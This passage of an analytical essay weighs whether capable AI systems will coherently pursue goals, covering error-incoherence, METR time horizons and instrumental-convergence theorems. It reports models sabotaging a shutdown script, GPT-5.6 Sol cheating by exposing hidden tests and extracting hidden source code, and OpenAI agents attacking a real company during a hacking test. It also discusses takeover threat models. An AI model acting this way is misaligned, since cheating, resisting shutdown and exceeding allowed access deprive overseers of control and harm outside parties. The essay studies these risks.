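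The original question was what a model's remaining errors are like, and these measures address a different one. Error-incoherence is useful for deciding whether to run a program twice, because it indicates how likely a second attempt is to repeat the first one's mistake. But it is a poor guide to whether a model has a goal, because it rises when a model learns to answer questions that it used to get wrong every time.

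A reader who defended the paper argued that it still bears on the risk of a wrong goal, because a very capable system with the wrong objective should fail in the same way each time, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. Failures that vary between attempts would then be some evidence against such an objective. RobertM replied that a model hiding its aims would behave well during tests and make only innocent, scattered mistakes.

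Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a further limit. They believe their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. Where such a mismatch exists, they expect it to account for most of the remaining error as models improve. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about the case in which people would most expect a capable model to pursue the wrong goal.

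### Asking the same question twenty times

A perfectly coherent person can give different answers to the same question if it is ambiguous or she doesn't care about the answer. Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions, each with one clear meaning and an answer that ought to matter. In one, a user who has drunk four beers and feels fine asks whether it is all right to drive home. Others ask the model what tools it has, or whether it has goals its developers didn't intend.

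They asked each model every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers that take position *k*, the model's score on a question is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

The effective number of positions is e^*H*. It is 1 if a model takes the same position every time and 2 if its answers divide evenly between two positions.

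The 16 chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Each took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Models that Graham and colleagues had trained further on narrow sets of examples were much less consistent. The least consistent was the version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, the standard example of emergent misalignment. It averaged about 2.4 positions per question. When asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, whereas the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time.

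Another model had learned a set of harmless facts that together match the life of Adolf Hitler. It often claims to be Hitler, and earlier researchers reported that it had taken on his persona. But when a user asks "Who am I?", it is just as likely to answer that the user is Hitler. The model seems to have learned to bring Hitler into any conversation, which is different from having his goals.

Some of this inconsistency could come from a general loss of ability. The insecure-code model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 94% to 78%. However, the Hitler model and several others contradicted themselves without losing any accuracy. Two models trained on politically slanted answers about economics became as consistent as the original model when an equal amount of ordinary data was mixed into their training.

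Graham and colleagues designed their test to catch only glaring contradictions, so a good score doesn't prove that a model is coherent. They also chose questions that developers train models to answer in a settled way, which favours ordinary chat models. But the results weaken one argument that more capable models will fail by pursuing a wrong goal. Researchers often use narrowly trained models as stand-ins for an AI that coherently pursues harmful ends, and these models give inconsistent accounts of who they are.

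### Two senses of coherence

A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that people use "coherence" for two different things, and suggested calling them relative and absolute coherence. *Relative coherence* is how well a system's parts work together, compared with how well they could if rearranged slightly. *Absolute coherence* is how much a system can bring together and keep working towards one end.

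The commenter's example was Google, which probably had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees. Its teams now duplicate one another's work and sometimes pursue conflicting goals. But the company has become far more coherent in the other sense as it has grown, since it can run a worldwide network of data centres, which ten people could not.

Someone can lose relative coherence by learning. A student who memorises a theorem can solve more problems than before, but if she doesn't see how it connects with the rest of her mathematics, she misses an opportunity and her knowledge fits together less well. Another commenter distinguished this from active conflict, as when a man wastes his effort by repeatedly making and breaking the same resolution.

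The survey questions were mostly about relative coherence, but they mixed it with having a goal that is easy to describe. The preference cycles described in earlier sections are also failures of relative coherence. Absolute coherence matters more for a system's power to change the world.

### How long can a model keep going?

The best-known measure of absolute coherence in AI is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds about half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons for 80% reliability. METR is a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it typically runs each model about eight times on every task, and then fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. One can write such a curve as

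P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success declines. If *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks, but it reaches 80% only on tasks of 3 hours or less.

METR estimates that GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, GPT-5 about 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tasks could no longer be used to measure the upper limit of its abilities. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

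When METR (2026) began measuring the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The tasks are also tidier than most work, since each is self-contained and a program can check the result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. He writes that the horizon at 80% reliability on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Both the benchmarks and the company figures show growth, but at different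 rates.

Horizons can rise even when errors are almost entirely random. Suppose a model never pursues a wrong goal, but in each hour of work it has a 5.6% chance of an accident that ruins the task. It will finish a 12-hour task about half the time, because 0.944¹² is about 0.5. If its developers halve the hourly risk, its horizon doubles to about 24 hours. Every failure is still an accident, so error-incoherence needn't have fallen, even though the model can now work towards one goal for twice as long.

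A model's time horizon depends on both what it is able to do and how fully it uses its abilities. Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities towards a given goal. Suppose a model can judge a parcel's weight accurately by weighing it five times, and can sort a list of weights without error. When asked to load the heaviest parcels first, it weighs each parcel once and often gets the order wrong. It has the abilities the task requires but doesn't fully use them, so it is not fully goal-directed on this task. Everitt and colleagues found that most models were not fully goal-directed across four kinds of task that combined several abilities.

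The goal-directedness measure captures how fully a model uses its abilities, which success rates leave out. A weak model that uses all of its ability can be more goal-directed than a strong one that takes shortcuts, even if the strong one succeeds more often. However, the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and their successors may use their abilities more fully.

### Does the goal come from the task or from the model?

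In both METR's tests and Everitt and colleagues' tests, people give the model its goal. Christiano's objection about long tasks therefore also applies, since a model can pursue an assigned goal well without carrying any goal from one task to the next.

Cheating is harder to classify. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The task gave the model the goal of passing, but the model's readiness to use forbidden means came at least partly from the model itself, since others cheated less under similar conditions.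 METR adds that the prompts in its software may also affect how often models cheat.

METR's August 2026 report on a large group of OpenAI's agents describes a more serious case, in which agents taking a hacking test attacked a real company, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

Such behaviour can be purposeful and still count as inconsistency. Suppose a model cheats in 30% of its attempts at a coding task and works honestly in the rest, and the researchers add a check that only honest work passes. The squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so error-incoherence is 0.21 / (0.09 + 0.21) = 0.7. By this measure, most of the failure is random. Whether the model cheats on a given attempt can be a matter of chance, but when it does cheat, it may take dozens of well-chosen steps towards a passing result.

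One way to find out where a model's aim comes from is to change its task and see whether the aim persists. Graham and colleagues describe models that sabotaged a shutdown script while working through a series of problems, despite being told to allow the shutdown. The models were apparently trying to finish their work rather than to stay on, since most of the resistance disappeared when other researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, kept its aim when its task changed, so that aim came from training.

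This kind of test is hard to apply to a model that has a reason to cooperate. Arghal and colleagues warn that as systems become more capable, good behaviour is weaker evidence of their objectives, because a system with some other objective may also benefit from helping people. Capability tests don't address this. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on difficult long tasks in September, it stated that its summary did not try to assess the model's alignment. A model that writes good code because its user asked for it could have the same time horizon as one that does so to be given more access. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find a situation in which doing what the user asked and gaining access require different actions, and in which the second model doesn't suspect a test.

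## Which arguments about AI risk depend on the claim?

If a model writes good code so that people will give it more access, the access is a means to some other goal. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that advanced systems would seek resources and freedom from interference whatever their final goals. The best-known argument that AI could be catastrophic relies on this prediction, but only some of the argument's steps require the AI to be a coherent maximiser.

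### From a fixed goal to a conflict over resources

Imagine that a museum tells a very capable machine to build the most complete beetle collection possible. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Money, land and computing power would all help the machine find beetles, so it will acquire them.
2. It would find fewer beetles if someone switched it off or changed its goal, so it will resist both.
3. There is always another beetle to look for, so it will never have enough, and in the end it will take resources that people need.

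The first step assumes maximisation. A machine that merely tends to collect beetles might buy them at auction for years without ever trying to buy the auction house. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that an incoherent system can bring about a result in many circumstances without taking every good opportunity to do so. Even a perfect maximiser may pass up such an opportunity if taking it conflicts with its other goals. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

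The second step assumes consistency over time, because the machine has to judge a future in which it collects butterflies by its present interest in beetles. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality requires this. If the machine's goal changes at noon, it can pursue beetles before noon and butterflies afterwards, so it never neglects a goal it has at the time. One objection in the LessWrong discussion of the paper is that AI systems may judge the future by their present values anyway, since people roughly do so and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. In that case, the machine's resistance to a change of goal comes from how people build it and not from rationality alone.

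The third step assumes a far-reaching goal. Grace says that someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of her shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Likewise, a machine whose goal is to assemble the best collection it can by Friday would gain little from acquiring land. Grace adds that people rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so there may not be much demand for AI systems that do, although training could produce such systems by accident.

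None of the steps requires a simple goal, since a machine with 500 goals would still have uses for land and energy. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but they are rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy.

A longer list of goals might include one that protects people, but whether it succeeds depends on its weight relative to the others. Suppose the machine's utility function gives 1,000 points for leaving people in control of the world and one point for each specimen. If seizing control would bring it 5,000 extra specimens, it will seize control. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping". If the total value of specimens instead levels off at 800 points, the machine will leave people in control. Adding hundreds of other terms need not change either result, so a complicated function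 can be as dangerous as a simple one, as with the greenhouse controller.

### Counting the ways to survive

Alex Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in many simple environments, most reward functions make it best for an agent to stay alive and keep its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that this tendency doesn't depend on the agent choosing the best action.

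Their first example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish at a cherry or an apple. We can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in six ways. The table shows what happens under each assignment to a player who takes the highest-valued outcome, and to one who always takes the second highest.

| Death | Apple | Cherry | Highest value | Second highest |
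|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | apple | death |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | cherry | death |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | apple | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | cherry | apple |

Each player survives under four of the six assignments, although the second never takes the outcome with the highest value. Whenever either player chooses death, swapping death's value with the apple's or the cherry's makes him choose a piece of fruit instead.

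Turner and Tadepalli's condition generalises these swaps. Let A and B be sets of outcomes, here death and the two fruits. A way of making decisions is *retargetable* from A to B with multiplicity *n* if, for every setting that leads to A, there are *n* rearrangements of it that lead to B, and all the settings produced in this way are different. So among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least *n* times as many lead to B as to A. In the Pac-Man example, *n* is 2. A program that heads for the ghost regardless of the values is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

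The theorem covers a wide range of systems because it assumes little about them. Turner and Tadepalli even include a program that picks one of three final outcomes at random, which survives two-thirds of the time because two of them involve surviving. "Seeking power" in this sense doesn't imply that a system would make any effort to protect itself.

The result also depends on whether the values apply to outcomes or to actions. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible moves. Suppose every move except climbing down a ladder is fatal. A program that chooses by values assigned to the moves will die under most assignments of values. A program that chooses by values assigned to what is on the screen a thousand steps later will usually survive, because it can reach far more screens by staying alive than by dying. Shah's twitching robot, which has a utility function over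 its own movements, is closer to the first program.

Greater capability matters here independently of coherence. The older learning algorithm DQN never got out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward could have sent it elsewhere. The later algorithm Go-Explore explores well enough that changing the reward can send it almost anywhere. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable in this way, and so eventually to produce systems that seek power in the real world under most choices of reward.

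The usual objection is that developers don't choose settings at random. Pac-Man survives under four of the six assignments, but he dies every time if the developer always uses one of the other two. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't prove anyone will build a dangerous system, and they call the step from the reward to the goals a system learns speculation.

Thorstad adds that training on a vast range of human writing should make extreme goals less likely. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, since the model gave up nothing by refusing, but the objection doesn't depend on this test. If training favours some goals over others, we have to find out which ones, and they could be more or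 less dangerous than a random selection.

### If an agent's desires were random

Even if a superintelligence's desires were random, its behaviour might be hard to predict. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines such an agent, called Sia, who maximises expected utility. By "random" he means that we have no reason to expect her to prefer any possible world to another, that she is as likely to like a world more than average as less, and that we can't infer from how much she likes one world how much she likes the others. He also allows Sia to care about her actions themselves, not just their outcomes. For example, if she is calculating the digits of π, she may not want to stop to take over the world.

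Gallow proves that when Sia compares any two options, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one is building an army and the other is gardening. But some patterns appear in her preferences when she has more than two options or can choose again later.

- Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. The average of several random numbers is rarely extreme, so a gamble over many outcomes is less likely to be her favourite option than a certain outcome is.
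- She leans towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose a different prize is on offer on each of ten days and she can take only one. If we know nothing about her tastes, there is only a 10% chance that the first prize is her favourite, so she will probably wait.
- She often leans towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can choose later between a red prize and a blue one, but a change in her desires would make her take the red one. She might most like to keep her desires and get red, to keep them and get blue, or to change them and get red. If these are equally likely, she will keep her desires two-thirds of the time.

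Gallow finds no general tendency to survive, acquire resources or improve technology. Sia's preference for later choices can lead her to risk her life. Suppose she can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so she is likely to play. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence is "mostly false", and that its true part gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

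Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea. He too assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he doubts that the threat of exploitation would make it do so. His agent cares only about final outcomes. Its utility function is chosen at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance, allows every possible utility function, and almost certainly gives the agent a preference between at least some outcomes. He measures the agent's power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about.

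An agent has a choice between a workshop with a saw and a drill and another with only the drill. If it can make everything in the first that it can make in the second, and more, it is more likely than not to choose the first. If the saw would help with every possible project, the agent is almost certain to choose the first workshop, and will accept at least a small risk to get the saw. Staying alive is usually a gain of this kind, since a living agent can choose to do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened if it were dead.

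Most real choices involve giving something up, and then it may be impossible to say which option offers more power. Tarsney proves this with an example. In a version with ten outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the others equally will choose the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 0.92. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second, which gives it 0.25 rather than 0.11. Which option a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common, and the definition of power doesn't determine that.

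Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is an exception. No maximiser of this kind would prefer anything else to it, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict a good deal about an agent with a real chance of such power, but much less about one that has many rivals and would have to risk a lot to gain a little. He doesn't claim that real systems will have random goals. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. For example, if everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza the others suggested, each of them has absolute power over the order.

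Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly about what counts as an outcome. If an agent may dislike seizing power as much as it likes the result, its behaviour is hard to predict. An agent that cares only about the result has a clearer use for power. Gallow and Tarsney both assume maximisation, but agents can tend to seek power without it. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies to any procedure that chooses based only on the expected utilities of outcomes, even one that often chooses badly.

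### Messy agents

If real systems are inconsistent, the classic argument may be much weaker. Grace points out that no physical system can maximise utility perfectly, so every real agent is at best a "pseudo-agent", which pushes towards certain results without being a maximiser. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It reliably tidies the house, but it doesn't look for new ways to do so, and nothing in its design would lead it to make itself more coherent.

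Grace also doubts that buyers will want systems as close as possible to maximisers. If a maximiser with slightly wrong goals is disastrous, a weaker one probably causes smaller problems, and its users will notice them. Employers often prefer someone who predictably follows the rules to someone who pursues the company's success in unforeseen ways. So a system might make Walmart profitable by forecasting sales and planning strategy, without considering how to manipulate everyone's brains.

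A commenter on Grace's page disagreed, arguing that in a competitive market, a system told to be the best possible investor will earn more than one told to behave like a human investor. Other critics replied that weakly goal-directed systems may well exist but won't matter, because the danger comes from the most capable systems that do pursue goals. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* examines her objections and still finds it likely that superhuman AI systems will be goal-directed, that their goals will be bad and that they will be able to overpower humanity.

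Inconsistency protects bystanders only if it affects what happens to them. Suppose a county's roads department values an hour of drivers' time at £12 when it plans junctions and at £20 when it plans bypasses. It wastes money, like the hospital with two prices for nurses' time, but it can still drain a marsh to build a bypass, and its inconsistency doesn't help the newts that lived there. They would be better off if another office in the department kept restoring marshes. A system far more capable than people might be inconsistent about many things and still have preferences about how to use land and energy. If it doesn't care about people, those preferences could be enough to harm them. Grace herself says that humans, who are not very close to being maximisers, are close enough to be alarming.

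How much this matters depends on how easily such a system could take over. Grace gives the example that ruling the universe would help her find romance, but would be so difficult that she never considers it. Her critics expect taking over to be much easier for a superintelligence. She agrees that it probably would be, but asks whether it would be easy enough to become the best way to achieve most goals. Gallow objects to the assumption that a more intelligent agent will have to sacrifice less to gain power, because what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants.

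Grace compares AI systems with corporations, which also pursue goals that differ from most people's and can do things no individual can. The basic argument for AI risk seems to imply that corporations will destroy the world, so she thinks it must be missing something that distinguishes AI systems from corporations. One reply is that people can't combine into a superintelligent corporation, and that if they could, its goals would be just as worrying. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with countries. A country may seek power without trying to wipe out every rival, perhaps because it cares at least a little about people elsewhere, and an AI system might likewise want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. Grace concludes that extinction is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

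### Arguing without the theorems

As Shah noted, people worried about AI can argue directly that developers will build goal-directed systems, without relying on coherence theorems. Joe Carlsmith's argument for AI risk, as Thorstad presents it, has this form. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. He also argues that systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use. His remaining premises are that some systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people, eventually enough to disempower humanity, and that this will be a catastrophe. None of these premises involves completeness, independence or expected utility.

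Thorstad replies that the argument still needs a strong claim about how much power the systems will seek. Most people want to be paid, but hardly anyone wants permanent control over humanity. Mistakes in training will probably give some systems slightly wrong goals, but he sees no good argument that the mistakes will be large enough to make them want that much power. The examples he considers, such as the agent that collected too many keys, mostly involve very simple systems. That objection applies less well to the OpenAI agents that attacked a real company, but they wanted to know how a test was scored, which is a far more limited goal than permanent control over humanity.

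Other dangers don't require an AI system to have goals of its own. A person could use an obedient system to plan an attack on a city's water supply. A system that controls an electricity grid could cause a blackout through the kind of error that Hägele and colleagues measured, even if it would have made the right decision on a second attempt.
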